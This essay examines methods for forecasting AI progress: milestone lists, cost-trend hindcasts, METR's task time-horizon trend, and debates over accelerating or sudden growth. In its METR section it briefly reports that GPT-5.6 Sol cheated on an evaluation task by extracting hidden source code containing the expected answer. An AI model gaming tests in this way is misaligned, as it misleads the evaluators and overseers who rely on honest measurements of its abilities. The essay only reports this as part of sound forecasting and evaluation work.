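| 5 | 2.28 | 1/5 | 1/16 | 0.31 | 1.94 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 1/6 | 1/32 | 0.19 | 1.97 |

The total never exceeds 2, so if AGI needed 2.5 units, this field would never reach it, even though a chart of its discoveries would show them accelerating forever.

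Lowering the threshold for what counts as a breakthrough can hide the problem. Suppose researchers count any discovery that adds at least 1/16 of a unit. By year 2.4 they have seen five breakthroughs, with shorter and shorter gaps between them. The sixth discovery adds only 1/32. If they keep their threshold, the breakthroughs stop without warning. If they lower it to 1/32, the acceleration continues, and they can lower it again for the next discovery.

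Berg agreed that a field can seem to accelerate while its real breakthroughs slow down. But he thought it would become increasingly doubtful to call discoveries breakthroughs in his sense as they shrank to an eighth of a unit. The reader answered that this doubt arises only eventually, and that the extrapolation looks sound until then. Lowering the bar would be even easier if each discovery added 99 per cent as much as the last, instead of half.

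That gentler version is less damaging to Berg than the reader suggested, because its early acceleration is real. Knowledge gained per year rises until about the hundredth discovery, then falls even though discoveries keep coming faster. Someone with only the dates could not tell the two versions apart. Berg's strict definition helps only if forecasters apply it equally strictly to old and new discoveries.

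### Kurzweil's and Modis's charts

The best-known charts of accelerating milestones cover far more than AI. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used one to argue that change is speeding up towards a "singularity" around 2045, when machine intelligence would transform human life. Much of his data came from the physicist Theodore Modis, but Modis had argued in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) that the growth of complexity had already reached its maximum rate.

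In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) says he made his list by pooling 302 events from 15 timelines and grouping them into 28 milestones, from the big bang to the internet. He admits that only 12 of the timelines were independent. One came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the data came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

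Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important. If I is that importance and Δt is the time to the next milestone, then

change = I / Δt

Under this formula, shorter gaps mean bigger changes by definition. For the first four discoveries in Zeno's field, with I set to 1, it gives changes of 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the discoveries add 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The formula gives rising changes here when they are falling, because importance falls proportionally faster than the gaps shrink.

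Modis fitted two curves to his data. An exponential curve put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and infinite change soon after 2022. A logistic curve, in which change peaks and then declines, put them in 2033, 2078 and 2146. The logistic fitted slightly better, but Modis called that a weak argument. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the same list can be read as half of a logistic curve or as the approach to a singularity.

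In a later update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that none of the milestones the exponential curve predicted had appeared. But he decided what counted as a milestone, and his list had no rule for what to include. Someone else could propose the smartphone of 2007, AlexNet in 2012 and the transformer in 2017, all within three years of the predicted dates. In 2012, the year AlexNet appeared, Modis saw no obvious candidate for a new milestone. Because the choice of milestones was a matter of judgment, we can't say for certain that the exponential forecast failed.

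Modis's newest list, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), has 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire. He dates the latest, which covers AI, big data and social media, to 2023, 10 years earlier than his logistic forecast and 14 years later than his exponential one. The new curve puts the next milestone around 2050. Some older dates have changed too. The 2012 list placed the emergence of *Homo sapiens* 555,000 years ago and fire 325,000 years ago, whereas the new one has fire first, 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* 300,000 years ago.

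The new curve fits well by the usual measure, with an R² of 0.98. But the eight oldest of its 13 values are each less than a thirtieth of the largest, so on a linear scale the fit depends almost entirely on the most recent milestones. Modis infers from the curve that societal complexity may now be at its peak. The last value comes from the 28 years between the internet, dated to 1995, and AI. Dating AI to AlexNet instead shortens that gap to 17 years and makes a peak much harder to see. Modis describes the method as approximate.

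### Lists that are denser near the present

Suppose a historian picks one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to 10 years ago. The gaps between events are 900,000 years, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90. Each gap is nine-tenths of the earlier event's age, so a graph of gap against age is a straight line on logarithmic axes. A historian who chose events the same way in 1900 would have drawn the same line, with the gaps shrinking towards 1900.

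The writer Kevin Kelly makes this objection to Kurzweil's chart on his blog, The Technium, arguing that such a graph always puts the singularity at about the present. Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) complained that, if the line continued, the singularity should already be imminent, not 40 years away. Kurzweil replied by email that extending a line on two logarithmic axes isn't valid, and that the time axis should be linear. He was right about the axes, but changing them would only bend the line, and the events would still cluster towards the present.

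Modis raises the same doubt about his own list. Someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He accepts that fading memory alone could explain the apparent acceleration.

Historians could test whether the acceleration is real by comparing milestone lists compiled at different times. If change has accelerated, lists compiled in 1900 and 2000 should show similar gaps between events before 1900. If change only seems to have accelerated because people forget older events, the 1900 list should include many nineteenth-century events that the 2000 list leaves out.

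If the acceleration is real, population growth may explain part of it. A larger population should produce more inventions, even if no individual becomes more inventive.

### Huebner's declining rate

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, the physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005) found that innovation had declined relative to population. He took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by world population. He fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results, which peaked in 1873. From this he estimated that technology had reached 85 per cent of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95 per cent in 2038.

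Dividing by population is a reasonable way to measure how inventive the average person is. But someone forecasting the next milestone needs the total number of inventions, and Huebner acknowledges that the twentieth century had more than the nineteenth. Multiplying his curve by world population gives the total rate of invention and shows how much it differs from the per-person rate.

| Year | Events per billion people | World population | Events per year |
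|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 16 | 1.3 billion | 21 |
| 1980 | 9 | 4.5 billion | 41 |
| 2024 (projected) | 3 | 8 billion | 23 |

On Huebner's curve, the number of events per year peaks around 1980, more than a century after the number per person does. The fall after 1980 comes partly from his choice of a bell-shaped curve, which has to decline after its peak.

Reason's *Creative Accounting* called the list of events subjective. A compiler can bias a list like this against recent innovation. For example, if a reference book has room for about the same number of entries from each decade, the number of entries per person must fall whenever the population grows. Modis's pooled timelines may have the opposite bias, because people writing a short history of everything tend to add recent events their readers will recognise.

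Huebner argued that his result, if anything, understated the decline. The book has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions, and removing minor improvements like these would make recent innovation look even slower, but only if the nineteenth-century entries include fewer minor improvements. Huebner asserted that they do but did not count them.

As a check, Huebner used patents granted to US residents per head of the US population, a rate that peaked around 1915. According to Reason, the rate had fallen by half by 1985 but was back to 75 per cent of its peak in 1999. Huebner noticed the upswing but still thought a bell curve was the better description. The rate kept rising, to roughly 500 patents per million people by 2019, compared with fewer than 400 at the peak in his chart. The patent record is therefore poor evidence for a limit on technology, although changes in patent law and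 company strategy may explain much of the rise.

Other replies accepted the decline but interpreted it differently. A review summarised in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005) suggested that people may invent less as technology meets more of their needs. According to *A dark age of Innovation?* (2005), Modis expected a long, slow decline mirroring the earlier climb.

### Mensch's clusters

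Economists have also used lists of innovations to look for cycles. In 1975 Gerhard Mensch argued that basic innovations, the kind that create new industries, cluster near the end of the downswing in each "long wave", a supposed economic cycle of about fifty years. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had linked innovation to these waves in 1939. Mensch reasoned that companies avoid risky new technologies while the old ones are profitable and turn to them only when profits fall. If the clusters were regular, a forecaster could predict when the next would come.

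John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete criticised Mensch's evidence in 1981. According to Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, they objected that he relied on a 1958 collection of case studies and selected from it somewhat arbitrarily. The compilers had not meant the collection to be representative and had focused more on inventions than on their commercial introduction. de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, add that Clark, Freeman and Soete found much weaker clustering, mostly at the start of an economic upswing. They also thought the date of an innovation mattered less than when it spread, which could be many years later.

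A list can also show clusters that are pure chance. If innovations arrive independently at a constant average rate, the number in a decade follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ per decade, the probability of exactly k is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

Suppose milestones occur at random, at an average rate of five per decade. The chance of nine or more in any particular decade is only 7 per cent, but the chance of at least one such decade in two centuries is 76 per cent. An economist who found one might look for a cause, even though chance alone could have produced it.

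In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. A higher variance, or overdispersion, means that events are more bunched than chance at a constant rate would produce. Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, combined earlier lists of basic innovations, counted each innovation once at its earliest date, and allowed for a long-term trend. They found overdispersion, and therefore some real clustering, but no regular interval between clusters and no sign that one cluster triggered another. They concluded that economists who attributed long waves to clusters of innovations had claimed more than the evidence supported.

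De Groot and Franses reached a different result with yearly counts from 1764 to 1976, finding cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. But their data cover only about three and a half 61-year cycles, and a combination of five cycles can fit many irregular series. Even if they are right, none of their cycles has the fifty-year length usually claimed for long waves.

The bunching that Silverberg and Verspagen found could also come from the lists, because historians may have studied some decades more thoroughly than others.

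There is some evidence of acceleration in their field. Silverberg reports that earlier work with Lehnert found a significant upward trend in the rate of basic innovations, of 0.5 to 1 per cent a year. At that pace the rate doubles every 70 to 140 years. Kurzweil claimed that the rate of major change doubles about every decade, which requires growth of around 7 per cent a year. The trend in basic innovations is also slower than population growth, which was about 1.3 per cent a year worldwide in the twentieth century. Fading memory could account for part of the trend.

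### What a usable list needs

People who compile milestone lists should set the rule for including events before they look at the dates. A list of AI breakthroughs could, for example, include any method that at least half of the leading systems used within five years of its publication. This rule would exclude slow ideas such as backpropagation, but it would do so equally in every period. It would also avoid right truncation by giving recent ideas as much time to qualify as older ones. The rule also has to define publication and name the leading systems in each year, or compilers could still choose dates that suited them.

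If several compilers work independently, we can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many events they all missed. Suppose one finds 40 events in a recent decade, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second compiler found half of the first one's events, so we can infer that its 30 events are about half of the total, which is then about 60. For an older decade, suppose they find 20 and 15, with 5 in common. The second found a quarter of the first one's events, so the total is again about 60. Each list has twice as many events for the recent decade, but the estimated total is the same for both.

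This works only if the compilers are independent. If both learned the history from the same textbooks, they will remember the same famous old events, and the estimate for the older decade will be too low. Even if they work independently, compilers alive today can share a bias towards recent events, so lists written at different times are more useful than many lists from one year.

Events need weights for importance that, unlike those in Modis's formula, don't depend on the gaps between events. For example, people compiling a list could score each AI method by how much it reduced errors on a fixed set of tasks, then add up the scores for each year. In Zeno's field, a running total would show the slowdown by the third discovery. Without reliable scores, forecasters can at least repeat the analysis with a stricter standard for including events and see whether the acceleration still appears.

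The pattern must also be unlikely to arise by chance. If events arrive at a constant average rate, every order of gaps is equally likely, so the probability that k successive gaps get steadily shorter is 1/k!. That is 50 per cent for two gaps, 17 per cent for three and 4 per cent for four. Berg's three examples have only two gaps between them, which would shrink half the time without any acceleration, so they are weak evidence for it.

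Modis's 14 milestones easily pass this test, since none of their 13 gaps is longer than the one before. But a constant rate is the wrong comparison for a list drawn from memory. If the chance of remembering an event falls in proportion to its age, the gaps will tend to shrink towards the present even when events happen at a constant rate. To show acceleration, Modis would also have to rule out that explanation, which he can't do from dates alone.

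A forecaster who uses Berg's estimator for AGI therefore has little historical basis for assuming that the gaps will shrink. Trying all three patterns is safer. If two breakthroughs are needed and the first is three years away, the patterns in the table above give estimates from about 5 to 14 years. The range is far wider if five breakthroughs are needed.

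## Testing an extrapolation from few data points

Forecasters who have regular measurements, such as a product's price each year, can extend the trend instead of relying on the spacing of milestones. They can test this method with a hindcast, in which they pick a past date, make a forecast from the data available then, and compare it with what followed. Researchers have made thousands of hindcasts for ordinary technologies, and the results help show how far to trust similar forecasts about AI.

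### Costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, ranging from transistors and solar panels to beer. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, changes each year by a constant amount plus random noise:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The constant μ is the drift, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10 per cent a year. The noise n(t) has mean zero and standard deviation K.

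In this model, shocks last, so if a shortage raises the price this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. Forecasters who instead fit a straight line to the data usually assume that the price will return to the line, which makes their long-range forecasts look more reliable than they are.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the average of the last m yearly changes as the drift and extended it. Two things can make the forecast wrong. New shocks will arrive, and the estimated drift may differ from the true one. Each of the τ future shocks has a variance of K², so together they contribute K²τ. The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. Extending it for τ years multiplies the mistake by τ and its variance by τ². The past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add up:

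error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With five past changes, this gives the following results.

| Years ahead | From future noise | From error in the drift | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1K² | 0.2K² | 1.2K² |
| 5 | 5K² | 5K² | 10K² |
| 20 | 20K² | 80K² | 100K² |

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that point, the error in the drift is larger. If K is 0.1, the 95 per cent range runs from roughly half the forecast cost to twice it five years ahead, and from roughly a seventh to seven times it twenty years ahead.

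Forecasters rarely know K either, and have to estimate it from the same few changes. Those changes may happen to be unusually similar, which makes the estimate of K too small and the later errors look enormous beside it. In units of the estimated K², the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

With m = 5 the extra factor is 2, so the expected squared error is 20 at five years and 200 at twenty. With m = 4 the factor is 3, and with m = 3 the expected squared error is no longer finite.

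### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen. From every year with at least five past cost changes, they forecast the cost in each later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

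The likely reason is that good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond modeled this by carrying a fraction θ of each year's shock into the next year's noise. They rejected a value of zero and found that 0.63 matched the errors well, which implies a correlation of about 0.45 between one year's noise and the next. The match is partly built in because they chose 0.63 to fit these same errors, but that single number had to fit 20 different forecast lengths.

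Using solar panel prices up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Without the correction for carry-over, the same drift and K would give a chance of about 1 per cent.

Forecast errors fell steadily as m increased from 4 to 16, so older data remained useful, and these technologies' trends must have been fairly stable. At the longest ranges, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

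The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies because their full records showed no clear improvement. One was nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known to leave these out, so this is another case of selection on success. Technologies with longer records also supply more of the forecasts, and American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for about a fifth of them. However, Farmer and Lafond found that giving each technology equal weight made little difference.

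Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. Memory chips had a drift of −0.45 and a K of 0.38, compared with −0.02 and 0.02 for milk. A forecaster should therefore expect large errors for anything that improves as fast as AI, even if its recent trend looks smooth.

### Does more information help?

Costs often fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles, a pattern known as Wright's law. This suggests forecasting costs from cumulative production instead of the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on 51 of the technologies. Forecasts based on production were only slightly better, even though they used the true future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

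Production usually grew at a fairly steady rate, and cumulative production grew more steadily still, so knowing it added little to knowing the date. For solar panels, the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year, and the logarithm of cost fell by 0.380 for each unit of that rise. Multiplying the two gives a change of −0.121 a year in the logarithm of cost, the same as the trend over time. For the same reason, replacing dates with the amount of computing power used to train AI would add little if that amount had grown steadily.

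Forecasting cost from production is more useful to a government deciding whether to subsidise a technology, because the subsidy would change how much companies produce. But this only works if production causes the fall in cost, and Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established that it does.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes one of the best-known trends in AI. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person, and the model itself usually works much faster. If t is that length and h is the model's time horizon, METR assumes that

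P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one-half.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released new estimates based on 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had the longest time horizon, at 320 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is about 31 times as long, or about five doublings. The projected date for reaching it depends on which years are included in the trend.

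| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | 167 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

The starting point is also uncertain, because METR's 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Starting from the top of that interval moves the earliest date in the table to October 2026 and the latest to December 2027. Starting from the bottom moves them to April 2027 and January 2029.

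Farmer and Lafond found that larger windows gave smaller errors, which is a reason to use the longer record. The fit since 2024 uses less than two years of data to forecast more than a year ahead. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first hint that progress had sped up in 2024 came from only six data points. But if the pace did change in 2024, including the older data would make the forecast worse. The random-walk formula can't be used to test for such a change because it assumes a constant drift.

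Even the choice of tasks affects the slope. When METR revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the line between them steeper without any new progress in AI.

### Later results

Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. By then, the trend since 2024 implied a time horizon of about 9 hours, and the trend since 2019 implied about 7. In March, METR (2026) put the model's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Counting only the tasks that METR had kept private, the figure was 7 hours 11 minutes. The same model therefore supports either trend, depending on whether the public tasks are included.

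Most of that gap came from a handful of public AI research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate. METR attributed the gap to how much a few tasks can affect the result.

METR had also found that a penalty in its calculation made the fitted curves too shallow. Removing it lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the January starting point of 320 minutes was probably a little too high.

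The next result favoured the faster trend. Models would reach a time horizon of 16 hours in April 2026 if the trend since 2024 continued, and in October if the trend since 2019 did. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, at 16 hours or more. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so the result can't show how far the model was ahead of the slower trend.

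People who knew the data well were also surprised. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that forecasts made a month earlier felt much too conservative. The trend from 2019 to 2025 had implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on whether cheating attempts counted as successes or failures. In one task, the model cheated by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A forecaster who had predicted the time horizon therefore could not clearly tell whether the prediction was right.

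### The limits of the tasks

A forecast of 167 hours extrapolates beyond the length of METR's tasks as well as beyond the dates of its data. None of the tasks in the March analysis took longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that took at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. Such estimates are rough, and METR calculated that about 80 per cent of them are within a factor of four of the true length.

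Even the middle of the range had few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most frontier progress in 2025 fell between one and four hours, where the original set had just 14 tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the measurements are good enough to show a trend over several years but too noisy to show one over a few months.

The assumed curve can also lower a model's time horizon when its results improve. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The added successes made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50 per cent at a shorter task length. METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the data and checked their predictions on groups of tasks it had left out. A simpler version with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that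 there was too little data to estimate a separate slope for each.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported continued progress that was becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models still did worse on work that requires judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

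Trends on well-defined tasks may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares these trends with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than extensions of METR's chart implied. This is good evidence that the two measures differ, but weaker evidence about the long-run pace of progress on real work, because four months is a very short record.

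### Faster than exponential?

An exponential trend has a constant doubling time. Some forecasters expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before. If the first takes D and each later one takes 10 per cent less, the time needed for k doublings is

D × (1 − 0.9ᵏ) / 0.1

| Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each 10 per cent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3D | 2.7D |
| 5 | 5D | 4.1D |
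| 10 | 10D | 6.5D |
| 20 | 20D | 8.8D |
| Infinitely many | Never | 10D |

The curves are hard to tell apart at first. After three doublings they differ by about 10 per cent, which is less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023, whose interval ran from 107 to 161 days. But only one of them ever reaches an infinite time horizon, after 10 times its initial doubling time. If that initial doubling time is 88.6 days, counted from November 2025, this would happen in April 2028.

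*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives the main argument for the faster curve. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, as the paper predicts, no finite time horizon could describe it, so the trend must at some point rise faster than an exponential. AI could also speed up its own development, which the paper models separately. But the argument doesn't establish when the curve should start to bend upward, and a shortage of chips, energy or investment could slow the trend before then.

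METR fitted several curves to data from models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. This is evidence against a strong acceleration in those years, but it can't rule out one that starts later. The title of a forum post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, summarizes the difficulty.

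The dispute began with an earlier model by the same group, published in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. That model gave a 40 to 45 per cent weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon took 10 per cent less time than the last. A critic ran the code with starting time horizons from 15 milliseconds to 4 hours. On the accelerating curve, the forecast date hardly changed, although the longest starting horizon was almost a million times the shortest, so the date depended almost entirely on the assumed acceleration rather than on present abilities.

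One of the modellers accepted that the results were probably wrong for very short starting time horizons. He said that he and his colleagues had in effect chosen the acceleration to suit the time horizons of the day, and would have thought it less likely if models had been much weaker. He still considered a substantial chance of acceleration reasonable. The critic also objected that the model counted the recent speed-up twice, as a sign that the curve was bending and as a sign that AI was helping researchers. The modeller replied that these were separate mechanisms.

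The critic's method is a good test of any forecasting model. If a forecast barely changes when the data change a lot, it mostly reflects the modeller's assumptions. Those assumptions may still be right, but readers should know which ones affect the forecast most.

The December 2025 version moved the median date for fully automated coding three to five years later. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, better modelling of how AI speeds up research changed the authors' views more than new evidence did. The date still depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Changing how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last can move it from 2028 to 2050.

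The *AI 2027* curve has had one fairly clear test. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) posted METR's figure of 25 minutes for GPT-5 at 80 per cent reliability. Another user replied that the accelerating curve was at four hours for the end of 2025. In February 2026, METR's figure for Opus 4.6 was only a little over one hour. The curve was therefore too steep on this measure, at least in its first year.

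METR's investigation of Anthropic's internal data, reported in November 2026, points the other way. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), an index of test results for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

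### Sudden jumps

Trends can also break in a single step. AI Impacts searched nearly 40 historical trends for sudden jumps and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. It found ten jumps that clearly amounted to more than a century of progress. The group was looking for jumps, so such jumps are probably much rarer in trends chosen at random.

One of the ten was the steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, which was far larger than any earlier ship and was not surpassed for about forty years. A forecaster who estimated the drift from a record ending in 1858 would have overestimated the size of ships for decades. Another was the first nuclear weapon, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives. Later weapons kept that advantage, so a forecaster who dismissed the first one as an outlier would have been badly wrong. Neither forecaster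 could have told from the size of the jump alone whether later ships or weapons would match it.

A jump followed by the old rate of progress leads to a different forecast from a lasting acceleration. If a new model is one doubling ahead of a trend that doubles every 196.5 days, every later milestone arrives about six and a half months early. If the doubling time halves instead, a milestone that was four years away arrives two years early. Zvi says a single jump at Mythos, with no other change of pace, could fit Anthropic's public models alone but doesn't fit once the unreleased models are included. A few recent data points can therefore decide between the two explanations, and people outside the company often don't have them.

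Farmer and Lafond's records include some breaks, so the errors they measured reflect breaks of that size. Hindcasting can't show how large the errors would be after a kind of break that never happened in the data.

### How to test an extrapolation

A forecaster can first hold out the latest measurements and predict them using the data available on several earlier dates. METR's January estimates are enough for a small example. Suppose the forecaster holds out Opus 4.5 and, for each of three earlier dates, calculates a doubling time from GPT-4 (March 2023) and the newest model at that date. This uses only the first and last points, as Farmer and Lafond's estimate of the drift does. The trend should also predict the held-out measurements better than simpler rules, such as assuming no further progress or using METR's original finding of a doubling every seven months.

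| Forecast made after | Time horizon then | Two-point trend | Seven-month doubling | No progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 60 minutes | 178 minutes | 146 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3, April 2025 | 121 minutes | 339 minutes | 249 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 214 minutes | 357 minutes | 305 minutes | 214 minutes |

The estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes. The two-point trend missed by an average of 0.36 doublings, compared with 0.52 for the seven-month rule and 1.47 for an assumption of no progress. However, the seven-month rule was more accurate in August. All three forecasts were for the same model, so they are much weaker evidence than three separate successes. Farmer and Lafond handled a similar problem with overlapping forecasts by running the whole test on simulated data with the same overlaps.

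A strict hindcast would use the estimates available at the time. With METR's older estimates for the same models, the February forecast is 137 minutes and the result is 289 minutes, more than double the forecast. The revised data make the trend look easier to predict than it was.

The forecaster should then repeat the test with different starting years, curves and sets of tasks. If changing the starting year moves the date for 167 hours from early 2027 to mid-2028, the published forecast should cover both dates. The forecaster can use the hindcasts to choose between the versions, but if they try dozens, one is likely to fit the past well by luck. The chosen version therefore needs another test on data that wasn't used to choose it.

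Published forecasts should give a range as well as a single figure. Over many forecasts, an 80 per cent interval should contain the result about four times in five. Very wide intervals would pass that test easily, so a score should penalise width too. For 80 per cent intervals, one standard score is

score = width + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside

Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster had predicted 4 to 16 hours for Opus 4.6 and another 6 to 8 hours. The wide interval spans 2 doublings and contains METR's estimate of about 12 hours, so it scores 2. The narrow one spans only 0.42 doublings but misses the estimate by 0.585, which raises its score to about 6.3. If the forecasts are instead scored against the estimate from the private tasks, 7 hours 11 minutes, the narrow one wins by 0.42 to 2. Forecasters therefore need to agree on which measurement will count before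 anyone knows the result.
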